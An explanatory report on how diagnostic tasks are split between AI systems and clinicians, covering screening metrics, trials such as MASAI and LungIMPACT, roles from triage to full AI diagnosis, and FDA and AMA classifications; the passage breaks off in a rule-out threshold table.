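# How Diagnostic Work Is Divided Between AI and Clinicians, and What It Does to Diagnostic Quality and Clinician Autonomy

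## How a diagnosis is made and how its quality is measured

Medical diagnosis means finding which disease or condition explains a patient's health problem. Clinicians (doctors, nurse practitioners, radiographers and others who examine patients or their images) have long divided this work among themselves. They now also divide it with artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns from examples to read an X-ray, estimate a risk or answer a medical question in ordinary language. An *arrangement* is a fixed division of one diagnostic task between an AI system and clinicians. It specifies who looks at a case, in what order, and who decides. In some arrangements, the AI sorts cases before a clinician sees them, or closes the ones it finds normal. In others, it gives a second opinion, or makes a diagnosis that a clinician then approves.

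How diagnostic work is divided between AI and clinicians affects how much disease is missed, how many healthy people have unnecessary tests, and how far a diagnosis remains the clinician's own judgement. Comparing these arrangements requires some understanding of what clinicians do when they diagnose and how researchers measure the quality of their diagnoses.

### From complaint to follow-up

*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, describes diagnosis as a process that begins when a patient notices a problem and seeks care. Clinicians then gather information, interpret it, and form a working diagnosis, and they repeat these steps until they know enough to act.

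An issue brief from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives an example. Ms. Hopkins, a 72-year-old with high blood pressure, comes in for a yearly check-up. Her smart watch has alerted her to an abnormal heart rhythm three times in the past month. She felt nothing and did not trust the watch, so she did not call. An electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, is normal. But her older sister has atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, and Ms. Hopkins wants to know whether she needs more tests.

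The complaint in this case came from the patient's watch. The clinician takes the history by talking to her, and learns about her blood pressure, her sister and her lack of symptoms. Many experts believe that the history and physical examination are enough to make the diagnosis in most situations, according to *Has sufficient information been collected?*, a guide from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine. Tests follow, but a normal electrocardiogram cannot rule out an abnormal rhythm that comes and goes. The clinician therefore keeps a list of possible explanations, called the *differential diagnosis*, which here includes intermittent atrial fibrillation, a less serious irregularity and a false alert from the watch. Each new finding makes some explanations more likely and others less likely. When one or two remain, the clinician checks whether the leading one explains all the findings.

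As the National Academies point out, clinicians aim to reduce doubt enough to choose the next step well, not to reach certainty. How much is enough depends on the stakes. Even a slight suspicion of a tear in the aorta justifies a scan because delay can kill, but clinicians want firmer evidence when a needless treatment could do harm. Follow-up shows whether the diagnosis was right. It also trains clinicians' judgement, because they learn how accurate they are by comparing their diagnoses with what patients turned out to have. When they never learn the outcome, they tend to count the case as a success.

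AI can be used at nearly every step of diagnosis. Ms. Hopkins's watch is one example. Warning systems inside the electronic health record are another, such as TREWS, cited by AHRQ, which alerts clinicians to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Image-reading algorithms are used at the testing step, and the US Food and Drug Administration has approved them for breast cancer on mammograms (X-rays of the breast), skin cancer in photographs and diabetic eye disease in pictures of the retina. Each of these algorithms answers a narrow question about one kind of image. Language models, which take in and produce text, have a much wider range of uses. A clinician can give one the patient's history and results and ask for a differential diagnosis or the best next test, and a model can also interview the patient.

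Reading tests more accurately improves only part of the diagnostic process, however. The National Academies describe nine steps in laboratory testing, from choosing the test to acting on the result, and judge the analysis itself to be the least prone to error. More errors occur before the analysis, when a clinician orders the wrong test, and after it, when someone misinterprets the result or fails to act on it.

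### Hits, misses and false alarms

Much of the vocabulary for measuring diagnostic quality comes from breast screening, because programmes examine very large numbers of mostly healthy women and count the outcomes. In an invented example with realistic numbers, 100 of 10,000 women have breast cancer. A reader (a person, an algorithm or some combination) detects 80 of these 100 cases and wrongly suspects cancer in 3% of the other women.

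| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called back for tests | 80 | 297 | 377 |
| Cleared | 20 | 9,603 | 9,623 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the reader flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of healthy people whom the reader clears, here 9,603 of 9,900, or 97%. Raising one tends to lower the other. Many algorithms produce a score, and whoever sets the threshold for calling women back can lower it to catch more cancers, but this also causes more false alarms. A single figure for "accuracy" doesn't separate missed cancers from false alarms. The reader in the table classifies 96.8% of the women correctly, while a reader who cleared everyone would be correct for 99% but would miss every cancer.

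Neither sensitivity nor specificity tells a woman who gets the call how likely she is to have cancer. That is the *positive predictive value*, here 80 of 377, or 21%. The *negative predictive value*, the share of cleared women who are in fact healthy, is 99.8%. Both depend on *prevalence*, the share of the group that has the disease, which is 1% in the table. Bayes' theorem gives the link:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

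Suppose the same reader now assesses 10,000 women at a clinic for breast lumps, 2,000 of whom have cancer. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the positive predictive value rises to 87%, because there are 1,600 true positives and 240 false ones. The negative predictive value falls to 95%, and the reader misses 400 cancers. A normal result is therefore much less reassuring at the clinic than in screening.

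Screening programmes also report the *recall rate*, the share of screened women they call back for further tests (3.8% in the table), and the *cancer detection rate*, the number of cancers they find per 1,000 women screened (8.0 in the table). England's programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026). The year before, 68,664 women went for further checks and 16,677 had cancer, according to Healthcare Management's *NHS England data reveals record breast screening level*. The positive predictive value was therefore 24%.

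The 20 missed women are harder to count because programmes do not run further tests on women they have cleared. Researchers instead wait and count *interval cancers*. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define these as primary breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years after the last scheduled one. The count is an imperfect measure of missed cancers, since some of these tumours grew after the mammogram and some missed ones cause no symptoms before the next round. It still has an advantage over the detection rate. A programme can raise detection by finding slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed anyone, whereas a fall in interval cancers suggests that it found some that would soon have caused harm.

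The same trial, known as MASAI, was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers fix beforehand. It randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers could conclude that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse, but not that it reduced interval cancers, since chance could produce a gap of that size.

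### Two readers and an arbiter

MASAI's comparison group had two radiologists because it followed the European standard of *double reading*. Two readers judge every mammogram, and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements, a step called *arbitration*. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* contrasts this standard with the United States, where one reader is the norm. An algorithm in Europe may therefore take over work that a second person does now, while in the United States it may add a second reading that most women don't get now.

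England makes double reading compulsory. The NHS guidance *Breast screening* (2024) lets each service decide when to arbitrate. A service may arbitrate only when the two readers disagree or, if it recalls too many women, also when both readers see something abnormal. According to the guidance, arbitration can reduce needless recalls but cannot raise sensitivity.

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) measured the effect of a second reader, using a year of records on 805,206 women at 33 English centres. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of the women, and recalling everyone flagged by either reader would have raised this to 6.19%. After arbitration, only 4.08% were recalled, yet the second reader still added 627 of the 7,055 cancers found, or 8.9%. Those extra cancers were smaller, and more of them were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the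 milk ducts, which in some women never become dangerous. The health benefit is therefore probably smaller than 8.9% suggests.

The trade-off was less favourable in a southern region of the Netherlands. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* found that the second reader there raised cancer detection from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screens and recall from 3.0% to 3.6%, which is seven or eight more recalls for each extra cancer detected.

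A second reading is more useful when it is independent of the first. The software used in English breast screening can hide the first reader's verdict from the second, but services can choose whether to use this option. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* found signs that second readers who could see the first verdict copied some of the first reader's decisions to recall women. Where only disagreements go to arbitration, these copied recalls skip it, so more healthy women are called back for tests. The effect on the number of cancers found was unclear.

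### Quality beyond accuracy

A correct diagnosis can still come too late. The National Academies count delayed diagnoses as errors, along with inaccurate ones, and think it likely that most people will experience at least one diagnostic error in their lifetime. Minutes matter for a stroke, while the *Breast screening* guidance allows two weeks from the mammogram to the result. An AI system that only reorders the queue can therefore improve diagnosis by getting urgent cases read sooner, even if the readings don't change.

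False alarms also cause harm, since the 297 healthy women recalled in the table face worry, more imaging and, for some, a biopsy. Missing a cancer is usually much worse for the woman concerned than a false alarm, but the table has about 15 false alarms for every miss. How many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed cancer is a value judgement that cannot be settled with statistics.

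Averages can also hide which patients a method serves badly. According to the National Academies, women are more likely than men to have a heart attack missed, perhaps partly because of bias and partly because their symptoms are more often atypical. Older people with pneumonia may show lethargy or confusion instead of fever and cough. In MASAI, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, at the same specificity of 98.5%. Among women with extremely dense breasts, where tumours are harder to see, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Even with AI, screening caught a smaller share of cancers in these women than screening without AI caught in women overall.

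Diagnostic quality can also be measured by what happens to patients. The European Commission's review of the evidence on double reading for its screening guidelines covers false positives and false negatives, but also deaths from breast cancer, the stage at which screening finds tumours, and advanced cancers in later rounds. Data on these patient outcomes take years to collect. The National Academies observed in 2015 that most research on diagnostic tests measured their accuracy and ignored their effect on patients. The MASAI trial goes further than most studies by following women until interval cancers appear, but it was not designed to measure deaths.

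### Written cases and real patients

Accuracy is even further removed from patient outcomes for language models, because much of the testing uses *vignettes*, written descriptions of a patient with an agreed right answer. Exam questions are the simplest kind. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a model from OpenEvidence, a company whose AI answers clinicians' medical questions, became the first to score 100% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Once a system has a perfect score on a test, the test can no longer separate the best systems from each other. An exam score also does not predict performance on harder material. *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (Boing Boing, 2026), relaying NBC News, describes an unpublished study in which an earlier OpenEvidence system,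 which had a perfect score on the US licensing exam, got fewer than 45 of 100 tougher questions right.

Even with harder questions, vignettes would leave out a large part of diagnosing, because somebody has already talked to the patient and picked out the facts that matter. Each case also has a definite answer, often an unusual disease, whereas many people who visit a general practice have nothing serious. A model that suggests rare diseases too readily could therefore do well on vignettes but raise many false alarms in a general practice. The score also measures only whether the answer is right. For a patient to benefit, the clinician has to see the answer, accept it when it is right, reject it when it is wrong, and then do something different that helps.

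Studies on stored records of real patients, unlike vignettes, reflect the true mix of cases, but nobody acts on the AI's output. Only a trial in care tests the whole sequence. In such a trial, researchers randomly assign patients, clinicians or clinics to work with or without the AI and record what happens. Vignettes are still useful because they are inexpensive, put no patient at risk and let every participant judge the same case. A poor score is a good reason to keep a system out of the clinic, while a high score is a reason to run the trial. Spichak found in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the models clinicians now consult lack both independent evaluations and real-world data on whether patients do better.

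### How many clinicians use AI

Many clinicians have adopted AI without that evidence. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026, and its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, said that 81% use AI in their practices. The full report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (AMA, 2026), supports a lower figure. It found that 72% had brought at least one use of AI into their practice, up from 38% in 2023, and another 9% were unsure what their practice offered. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. By November, more than half of physicians in a survey by Doximity, which sells AI tools to doctors, said they used AI daily (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician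 workflows*).

A study in JAMA followed about 950,000 US clinicians on the AI tool OpenEvidence and found that monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Diagnosis accounted for 13.9% of their questions, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the study measured use but not whether the answers were right, as Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) points out. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of the questions fell outside the clinician's own field, where clinicians are least able to notice a wrong answer.

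## The roles an AI system can take in a diagnosis

A doctor who types a question into a chatbot decides when to ask and what to do with the answer. Software that reads medical images usually leaves the doctor less choice, because the hospital decides in advance which images it analyses, when its output appears and what happens next. The same algorithm can therefore take very different roles. If a program scores chest X-rays from 0 to 100 for signs of disease, a hospital could use the scores to reorder a radiologist's worklist, or it could send patients with low scores home without any radiologist looking at their X-rays.

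Five questions tell these roles apart:

- Who judges the case first?
- Do the AI and the clinician each form a judgement without seeing the other's?
- Who can close the case, that is, issue a result that takes effect without further checking?
- Which cases does the arrangement cover?
- What happens when the AI and the clinician disagree?

Software in any role often finishes its analysis before anyone opens the image, so whether it comes "first" depends on when its output reaches the clinician or starts to affect the case.

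### One chest X-ray in six roles

In an invented example, a 61-year-old man has had a cough for a month. An early lung cancer appears on his chest X-ray as a faint shadow, partly hidden behind the collarbone. A radiologist or an AI system could miss it.

In *triage*, the software's output determines how soon a clinician examines the X-ray, or how many clinicians do. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) models the simplest version as a queue in which flagged X-rays are read before unflagged ones, instead of in order of arrival. Suppose 19 X-rays are ahead of the man's and each takes three minutes to read. He would wait 57 minutes. If the software flags his X-ray, it goes to the front, and the 19 other patients each wait three minutes longer. The total waiting time stays the same, so triage helps only if it brings forward the patients for whom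 minutes matter. An hour's delay can matter for a collapsed lung, but not for this man's cancer. Hall (2026), in *FDA Issues Breakthrough Device Designation for AI CXR Triage Software for Pneumomediastinum*, describes a program that flags two conditions on chest X-rays, one of which is a collapsed lung. (The designation speeds up the FDA's review of a device but does not permit its sale.) If the software misses the man's shadow, a radiologist still reads the X-ray, but later than if it had been flagged.

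In *rule-out*, the AI closes the case as normal and no clinician examines it. If the AI misses the shadow, the man gets a normal result, and the cancer grows unnoticed until his symptoms worsen or someone takes another image. Rule-out covers only part of the caseload. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal under which software would report only the chest X-rays it classes as normal with high confidence, while the rest went through the hospital's usual workflow. The confidence threshold determines the share of cases ruled out. In the breast-screening studies reviewed in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), the share ruled out ranged from 20% to 70% of examinations.

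For a *second opinion*, the radiologist and the software judge the X-ray separately. If the radiologist records it as normal and only then sees that the software has flagged the shadow, the hospital needs a rule for resolving the disagreement. The radiologist could look again and decide, which Jia and colleagues call a sequential workflow. A colleague could arbitrate. Or the hospital could order a scan for every patient flagged by either the radiologist or the software. The choice of rule can greatly affect how many patients are recalled. One study in the review by Sossavi and colleagues simulated the last rule at a Munich breast-screening centre whose recall rate was already unusually high. Recalls would have risen from 13.4% under ordinary double reading to as much as 25.5%, with no more cancers found.

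With *concurrent support*, the radiologist sees the software's mark on the shadow as soon as she opens the image, so she is less likely to overlook the shadow. But if the software has missed it, the unmarked image may reassure her. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports on a product of this kind, which detects and locates suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays.

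In *ratification*, the AI gives the radiologist a finished diagnosis to approve, edit or reject, and nothing takes effect until she decides. For this patient, the AI might draft a report that describes the shadow and recommends a CT scan. If the draft instead described clear lungs, she would have to notice the shadow herself. Aidoc's First Read, which drafts report text from chest X-rays, received the FDA's breakthrough designation in 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026).

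Finally, in *full AI diagnosis*, the software's result takes effect, whether positive or negative, without a clinician judging the image first. The man would receive either an all-clear or an appointment for a scan. An existing example is IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. According to Innolitics' *K203629*, a copy of the FDA's summary, its permitted use is limited to adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it works with one model of camera.

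| Role | Who judges first? | Separate judgements? | Who can close the case? | Which cases? | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | AI | Partly: a case's place in the queue is a hint | Clinician | All that the software can analyse | The clinician's reading stands |
| Rule-out | AI | Only the AI judges the closed cases | AI, but only as normal | Those the AI scores as clearly normal | No disagreement can arise on closed cases |
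| Second opinion | Either | Yes | Clinician or arbiter, unless a fixed rule decides | All, or a chosen group | Second look, arbitration or a fixed rule |
| Concurrent support | Both together | No: the clinician sees the AI's output | Clinician | All that the software can analyse | The clinician decides, perhaps without recording the disagreement |
| Ratification | AI | No: the clinician starts from the AI's diagnosis | Clinician, by approving | All that the AI drafts | The clinician edits or rejects |
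| Full AI diagnosis | AI | Only the AI judges | AI, as normal or diseased | All within the permitted use | No disagreement can arise before the result takes effect |

A hospital can also combine roles, for instance by using software to close the clearest cases and to support the radiologist on the others. Jia and colleagues propose criteria for this approach, called case allocation.

### Roles that are easy to confuse

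"Screening" has two meanings in this field. Screening a population means testing people who have not come to a doctor with a complaint. Pre-screening cases means having software sort images before a clinician looks at them, whatever brought the patients in. The man with the cough is not taking part in screening, although software may pre-screen his X-ray. A breast programme screens women whether or not it uses software. A normal result is less reassuring in people with symptoms, so a rule-out threshold that is safe in a screening programme may not be safe in a clinic.

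Researchers and companies often use "triage" for rule-out as well. Sossavi and colleagues put both under that heading, and Vara, a Berlin company with a European certificate for software that reports normal mammograms without a radiologist, calls this function "Autonomous Triage". But moving a case up the queue carries quite different risks from closing it. If the software wrongly scores an X-ray as normal, the patient's diagnosis is delayed under triage but missed under rule-out. Workload figures help to show which of the two a study tested. Reordering a queue doesn't reduce the number of readings, so a study in which "triage" halved that number must have removed either some patients' only reading or their second one.

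A second opinion differs from a suggestion seen from the start because agreement is stronger evidence when the two judgements are made separately. Suppose a radiologist and the software each miss 20% of cancers. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2), and at least one would flag the other 96%. If the radiologist simply followed the software, the pair would miss 20%, as the software would alone. Real pairs fall between these figures, partly because some tumours are hard for both to see. The benefit depends on the radiologist committing to a reading before she sees the software's output. If she can open that output whenever she likes, the hospital may be using concurrent support while believing it has bought a second opinion.

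In both ratification and a second opinion by the clinician, the AI goes first. For a second opinion, the clinician reads the X-ray without knowing the AI's result, and someone then compares the two. In ratification, she starts from the AI's diagnosis and can finish by approving it, which makes ratification faster. According to Imaging Technology News, First Read is meant to reduce the time radiologists spend on both reporting and interpretation. Saving time on typing does not harm the diagnosis, but shortening the interpretation is riskier because the radiologist may look less carefully.

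### Hard cases

Some tools both reorder the queue and mark the image. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* studies a program that sorts X-rays into normal and abnormal and displays a heat map, a coloured overlay showing where the suspected abnormality is. Such a tool performs triage until the doctor opens the image and provides concurrent support from then on. The triage saves time for urgent patients, and the marks can change what the doctor sees.

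A trial that tests an AI system's roles together may not be able to separate their effects. In MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography, the software's risk score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. Sossavi and colleagues report that mammograms scored 1 to 7 had one reader, who saw no marks from the software. Those scored 8 or 9 had one reader with marks, and those scored 10 had two readers with marks. Extra readers cannot explain why the AI-supported group had higher sensitivity than the comparison group, because every mammogram in the comparison group had two readers. The marks may explain it, or the radiologists may have looked harder at mammograms they knew to be high-risk.

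A harder case to classify is a clinician who may overrule the AI but sees only a summary. Suppose a radiologist receives one line, "chest X-ray normal, confidence 97%", with buttons to approve or reject it. She cannot notice a shadow behind the collarbone that the AI missed, and she has no reason to reject the result unless it conflicts with something else she knows about the patient. In practice the AI makes the diagnosis and she holds a veto that she has little basis for using. "Full AI diagnosis with a veto" is a more accurate name for this than "ratification", which is better kept for arrangements in which the clinician can inspect the evidence and has time to do so. A similar concern arises with stroke alerts sent to doctors' phones. Innolitics' *Brainomix 360 Triage LVO*, another copy of an FDA summary, describes the compressed images in the phone app as informational only. Doctors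 must view the full images on a diagnostic screen before they make decisions about care.

If a doctor reviews only a sample of the cases that the AI has closed, the AI's role is still rule-out, because most patients' results go out without any clinician having looked. In the previous section's invented screening example, 9,623 women were cleared, 20 of whom had cancer. If an AI had cleared them all and a doctor re-read a random 5%, about 481 mammograms, the sample would contain one of the 20 cancers on average, and more than a third of the time it would contain none (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Sampling can reveal that software has become much worse, but it protects very few individual patients. If the doctor instead chose the cases most likely to be wrong and reviewed them before the results went out, that would be case allocation, since some patients would get a clinician's judgement and others would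 not.

### How the FDA and the AMA classify diagnostic AI

The FDA sorts image-reading software by its intended use. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines four relevant classes in radiology:

- Triage software (CADt) notifies clinicians of images that may be urgent. It does not mark the image or remove any case from the queue.
- Detection software (CADe) directs the clinician's attention to parts of an image that may be abnormal. Its intended use excludes triage and recommending a diagnosis.
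- Diagnosis software (CADx) characterises lesions as suspicious for cancer.
- Combined software (CADe/x) finds abnormalities and characterises them.

All four classes leave the diagnostic decision with a clinician, so none of them covers rule-out or full AI diagnosis. The FDA class closest to full AI diagnosis is retinal diagnostic software, which can identify disease by itself. However, the eCFR requires a warning that the software gives "a screening diagnosis only" and that patients need follow-up care.

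There is also no separate class for second opinions. The regulations require the label of detection and diagnosis software to describe the intended "reading protocol", where a manufacturer would specify whether the radiologist reads the images before or after seeing the output. Two products in the same class can therefore take different roles.

The class also determines what the manufacturer has to prove. Makers of detection and diagnosis software must show that clinicians perform better with it. Makers of triage software must test the algorithm's accuracy and show that the software triages effectively, for example by shortening the time until someone reviews an urgent image, but they do not have to show that doctors reach better diagnoses.

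In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition from Harrison.ai to exempt some products in these four classes from review before sale. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency said detection and diagnosis products are not interchangeable, because they need different methods of evaluation. It also rejected the argument that radiologists would readily notice if a change had made the software worse. Often nobody knows the patient's true condition until after a wrong output has led to a misdiagnosis.

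The American Medical Association's classes serve a different purpose. The AMA maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes that US doctors use to report their services for payment. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts software mainly by its output:

- *Assistive* software provides clinically relevant data but no score, classification or conclusion, and a clinician must interpret the data.
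- *Augmentative* software produces a new measure that helps in managing the patient, such as a risk score, but does not interpret it independently.
- *Autonomous* software produces an interpretation without a clinician's involvement at the time.

A heat map on the man's X-ray would probably be assistive, and a validated score for his risk of cancer would be augmentative. But a hospital could use the same score for triage, for rule-out or as a second opinion, so knowing a system's class is not enough to know its role.

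The autonomous class has three levels and includes arrangements that few people would call autonomous. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment that a clinician must accept or reject, which is close to ratification. At Level II, the clinician has a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens, much like the radiologist with the one-line summary. At Level III, the software starts the action itself, and clinicians review its performance, typically over many cases. Vara uses "autonomous" only for software that reports a case in place of a radiologist. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* argues that a single autonomy label can hide important differences in how much the software does and how much humans oversee it. It recommends reporting several dimensions separately, including who can override the system and who remains accountable.

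The AMA is also still changing the boundaries between its classes. Its *Appendix S* (2025) required a clinician's interpretation and report for augmentative services, but the 2026 definition does not include that general requirement. The changes matter because more services now depend on these classes. The number of classified codes has grown from one in 2021 to 43, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

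### Why the label may not describe the use

A device's label describes the use that its manufacturer intended and the regulator reviewed. Doctors who work with the device may never have read the label, so they may use the device in other ways. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), which wrote the triage class into the regulations, lists clinicians' use of the output to make the diagnosis as one way such software could cause harm.

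The FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to health care providers, covered software that flags brain scans for a possible blocked large artery, a common cause of stroke. Information from real-world use suggested that providers might not know the software was only for prioritizing scans. The letter reminded them that a scan without a flag may still show a blockage, and that some products do not check every artery. It gave no figures on how common misuse was.

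Interviews with primary care doctors show that a tool's role can change without anyone deciding to change it. In the chest X-ray study, one doctor liked the program because, when an X-ray was clearly normal, "we can discharge the patient much faster". Another accepted that a few patients might have to come back if doctors failed to catch the software's errors. Doctors were more hesitant about X-rays flagged as abnormal, and some preferred to wait for the radiologist's report because the program raised too many false alarms. Everyone still calls the program's role triage, but it gives concurrent support when a doctor studies the X-ray herself before sending the patient home, and it rules out disease for that visit when she relies on the word "normal".

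European medical device rules have a similar gap. They distinguish software that informs a clinical decision from software that drives one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that this distinction rests on the manufacturer's stated purpose, while the software's actual influence depends on how people use it. A busy radiologist who approves every draft within seconds has let the software drive the decision, even if the manufacturer labels it as informing her. To find out which role a tool has taken, a hospital would have to check what its clinicians do, such as whether they open unflagged images before discharging patients and how often they change a draft.

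## AI before the clinician: ordering the queue and closing normal cases

An AI system that sorts cases before clinicians see them can save time by changing the reading order or by reducing the number of cases clinicians read. Reordering is less risky, but it helps only if there is a queue and earlier reading leads to earlier care.

### How much time reordering saves

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how the benefit depends on the length of the queue. Suppose images arrive at random, one radiologist needs S minutes for each on average, and reading keeps her busy for a share ρ of the time. In a standard model, the average wait when she reads in order of arrival is:

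S × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

Now suppose software moves a share p of the images to the front, and the radiologist always finishes the image she has open. The average waits become:

flagged images: S × ρ ÷ (1 − pρ)

other images: S × ρ ÷ [(1 − pρ) × (1 − ρ)]

With three minutes per image and one image in ten flagged, the waits in minutes are:

| Radiologist busy | Order of arrival | Flagged images | Other images |
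|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 27.0 | 3.0 | 29.7 |
| 50% of the time | 3.0 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Flagged patients save 24 minutes in the busy department, while everyone else waits almost three minutes longer. In the quiet department, flagged patients save less than a minute and a half because there is hardly any queue.

*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the FDA and the University of Chicago, found the same pattern within one academic hospital. The study compared patients with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, before and after the hospital introduced triage software. During working hours, the average time from scan to first report fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes. On nights, weekends and holidays, when images arrived about every 3.2 minutes instead of every 2.2, it went from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes,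 a difference that chance could explain. The team's queueing model predicted savings of 29.6 and 2.1 minutes, close to the actual savings, which supports the explanation. However, the study was a before-and-after comparison, and the researchers had to discard about a third of the scans because the recorded times were impossible.

Reordering can save more time when the queue is long. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of clots found on scans taken for other reasons, which often sit in a routine queue. In that study, the median time to a report fell from 7,772 minutes, more than five days, to 148 minutes. Another study of such clots found no significant change.

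Software that detects only one disease can move back patients who have a different urgent one. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* examines this problem for stroke, where a hospital might have software to detect a blocked artery but none to detect bleeding around the brain. Its simulations of brain imaging show that triage shortens the wait for targeted conditions but can substantially lengthen it for urgent conditions that no software targets. A hospital with several programs can rank their flags by urgency instead of treating them all alike, which generally saves more time for the most urgent condition but makes patients with other time-sensitive conditions wait longer. The model includes only one radiologist, so it estimates the largest likely gains and delays.

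### When a faster report changes nothing

The LungIMPACT trial tested whether reordering the X-ray worklist helps patients with suspected lung cancer. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that primary care had requested from five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, the AI software moved X-rays it classified as abnormal up the worklist. Radiologists could see the software's marks on every day of the trial, so the two groups of days differed only in the order of the worklist.

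With prioritisation, the median time to a report fell from 47 to 34 hours. But the median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without it, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with it and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The stage at diagnosis did not differ either. The researchers concluded that hospitals deploying AI for these patients should not include worklist prioritisation.

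Saving 13 hours on the report had little effect because the next step was so slow. Patients in England typically waited 15 days for a chest CT, according to the trial report. In an earlier study by members of the same team, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients for a CT the same day, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 to 32 days. Woznitza and colleagues therefore suggest that an AI flag should prompt an immediate human review and, if the reviewer agrees, a set of further tests. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes a similar approach, in which a free risk model called Mirai is used to select women for faster evaluation in a service for patients who often struggle to get care.

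A study from Singapore found a much larger time saving, but it is hard to attribute to reordering. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026), eight radiologists read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, then read them again at least four weeks later from an AI-sorted list. The average time from the start of a reading session to a finished report fell from 876 to 82 minutes. But in the second round the software also helped write the reports, and the median time spent on each report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds. Normal X-rays were also finished 89% sooner, which reordering alone could not have achieved, because triage sends them to the back of the queue.

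### AI interviews before the visit

AI can also question patients before they see a clinician. A language model might ask about symptoms a day before an appointment and give the doctor a summary, or advise the patient to call an ambulance, book a visit or stay at home.

If the patient sees a doctor after the model takes the history, the main risk is a poor summary. Some patients mention chest tightness only when asked about exercise. If the model doesn't ask, the summary may omit the symptom, and a doctor who reads a tidy summary has little reason to take the history again. Advice about where to seek care carries a different risk. It is triage when the model tells someone to see a doctor next week instead of today, but it is rule-out when the model tells them they don't need a doctor, and there is no image to check later.

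A trial that measures only consultation length or patient satisfaction would miss the most dangerous errors. To find them, it would have to follow the people for whom the model recommended staying at home and count how many had a serious disease.

### Where to set the rule-out threshold

In rule-out, the threshold is the score below which the AI closes a case. In a hypothetical screening programme, 10,000 women have mammograms and 80 of them have cancer. The AI closes 6,000 cases, including four with cancer.

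The negative predictive value is 5,996 ÷ 6,000, or 99.93%. It is high largely because only 0.8% of the women have cancer. Closing 6,000 cases at random would give 99.2%. The number of missed cancers is more informative, since random closing would miss about 48 and the AI misses four.

Those four also limit what the whole arrangement can achieve. Even if the clinicians make no mistakes on the remaining 4,000 cases, they can find at most 76 of the 80 cancers, or 95%. Among the cases they read, the prevalence of cancer has risen from 0.8% to 1.9%. Moving the threshold changes all these figures, as in this table, where the first and last rows show invented alternatives:

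| Cases closed | Cancers closed | Negative predictive value | Highest possible sensitivity | Prevalence among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 99.97% | 98.8% | 1.1% |
| 6,000 | 4 | 99.93% | 95.0% | 1.9% |
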